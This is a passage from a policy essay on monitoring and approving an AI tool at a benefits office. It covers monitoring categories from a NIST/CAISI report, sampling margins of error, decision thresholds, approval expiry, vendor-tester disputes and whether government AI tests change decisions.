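*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a CAISI report also known as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to divide monitoring into six categories. The table applies these categories to the benefits office, with suggestions for what an outside body could do.

| Category | Question for the benefits office | Possible work for an outside body |
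|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the tool still find missing documents? | Check a random sample of claims each month |
| Operations | Does it slow down or stop on busy days? | Compare the vendor's logs with the office's |
| Human factors | Do caseworkers still question its advice? | Interview and observe staff in confidence |
| Security | Can a doctored letter manipulate it? | Try new attacks after each update |
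| Compliance | Does its use still match the law and the approval? | Inspect records of real decisions |
| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups lose benefits more often? | Combine results from several offices |

The report mainly lists unsolved problems. Participants said they lacked trusted guidelines, monitoring could intrude on privacy, and organisations had little incentive to report incidents. The report doesn't show which monitoring methods work best, so an agency still has to test its own methods.

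Functionality is hard to monitor because the office often learns the right answer late or never. If both the tool and the caseworker overlook a document, the file looks like any other. The office can't rely on complaints, since claimants may not know software was involved, and surveys tend to attract people who are already unhappy. A random sample avoids both problems.

If reviewers check 200 claims a month and 5% contain an error, the margin of error is about three percentage points. A rise to 7% would be hard to see in one month, but six months of samples would narrow the margin to 1.2 points. For a faster warning, the outside body can keep a fixed set of held-back claims and run the tool on them after every update. This set only reveals changes in the software, so the monthly samples are still needed to detect changes in the claims.

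Workshop participants complained that third-party evaluations were often one-off events. An outside body that stays involved for several years can follow each new version of a product and compare the agencies that use it. A serious error that may look like bad luck in one office suggests a fault in the software if it also occurs in several others.

The contract must also specify who acts on a warning. Rao and colleagues list responsibility for monitoring and repairs among the open questions. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the remaining tasks. Until there is an accepted standard, the agency should name the person who can switch the tool off and specify how long the vendor has to respond and how staff will process claims in the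 meantime.

### Making the decision

The agency should write its decision rule before it sees the results. For example, the benefits office might approve the tool only if the upper limit on its serious failure rate is below 1.5% and caseworkers who use it miss significantly fewer documents than those who don't. Under the same rule, if the evidence is inconclusive, the office would keep its current practice and decide whether more testing is worth the money. Without a provision for inconclusive evidence, managers will be tempted to treat "no significant problem" as a pass.

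The threshold depends on values as well as statistics. If caseworkers alone make serious mistakes in 3% of claims, a tool held to a limit of 1.5% could spare many people harm. The office should still check who bears the remaining errors, because a lower total may be unacceptable if most of them fall on disabled claimants.

Changing a threshold is sometimes justified. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for one task after the work ended, because the materials they supplied had made the original standard unreasonable. They made the change before learning which participants had used AI, and they reported it. An agency can take a similar precaution by having someone who hasn't seen the results approve any change.

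The approval should cover only the version and uses that the office tested. For example, a tool approved to flag missing documents does not have permission to stop payments. The office should also list in advance which changes require a full retest, such as a new underlying model, and which need only a short check.

An expiry date prevents an old approval from continuing by default. Approval for the benefits tool might last a year, or end sooner if the vendor replaces the model or the benefit rules change. Testing should restart several months before the expiry date, or the office will have to choose between extending an outdated approval and creating a backlog of claims.

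The vendor and the tester may still disagree when the decision is due. Suppose the tester counts 12 serious failures in 1,000 claims, and the vendor blames five of them on caseworkers. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.9% with 12 failures and about 1.3% with seven. The system would meet a 2% threshold on either count, but it meets the office's 1.5% threshold only on the vendor's. The official then has to choose one count and give a reason, with both on the record, because nobody would believe a compromise figure.

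In this case the tester probably has the better argument. If caseworkers make certain mistakes only when they use the tool, those mistakes are part of the tool's effect, whoever is to blame.

The official who approves the tool is responsible for accepting the remaining risk, the tester for the accuracy of the evidence, and the vendor for what it disclosed. If the tester also approves the release, it will have a reason to defend the system when something goes wrong, and so will be less useful as a monitor.

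### Known effects of government tests

The clearest effects so far are changes to products. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that both companies described concrete security improvements resulting from research and evaluations that CAISI carried out with the UK institute. The claim is credible, because a developer that learns of a specific weakness can fix it and test the fix. But CAISI is describing its own success, and the companies chose what to publish. The companies might also have found some of the weaknesses themselves a few weeks later.

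Evidence of wider effects is much weaker. A list of repairs can't show how many attacks they prevented or whether the next model was safer from the start. Comparing tested and untested models wouldn't isolate the effect of testing either, because governments tend to choose the most capable models, whose developers may also have the most safety staff. The evaluations seem to have had little influence on the American release decisions of 2026, which gives some reason to doubt that testing has wider effects.

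For systems in public services, Amsterdam's pilot is better evidence that a test can change a decision, because the city abandoned the model after seeing the results. But one case can't show how often other agencies ignore poor results.

Governments could learn with little effort whether tests change decisions. Before each test, the agency or developer could write down what it would do without the test, including the release date and safeguards. Afterwards, it could record what it did and which findings changed the plan. A test that changes nothing may still be worthwhile, since the original plan may have been sound. But if 50 tests in a row change nothing, governments should check whether the tests came too late or nobody read the results.
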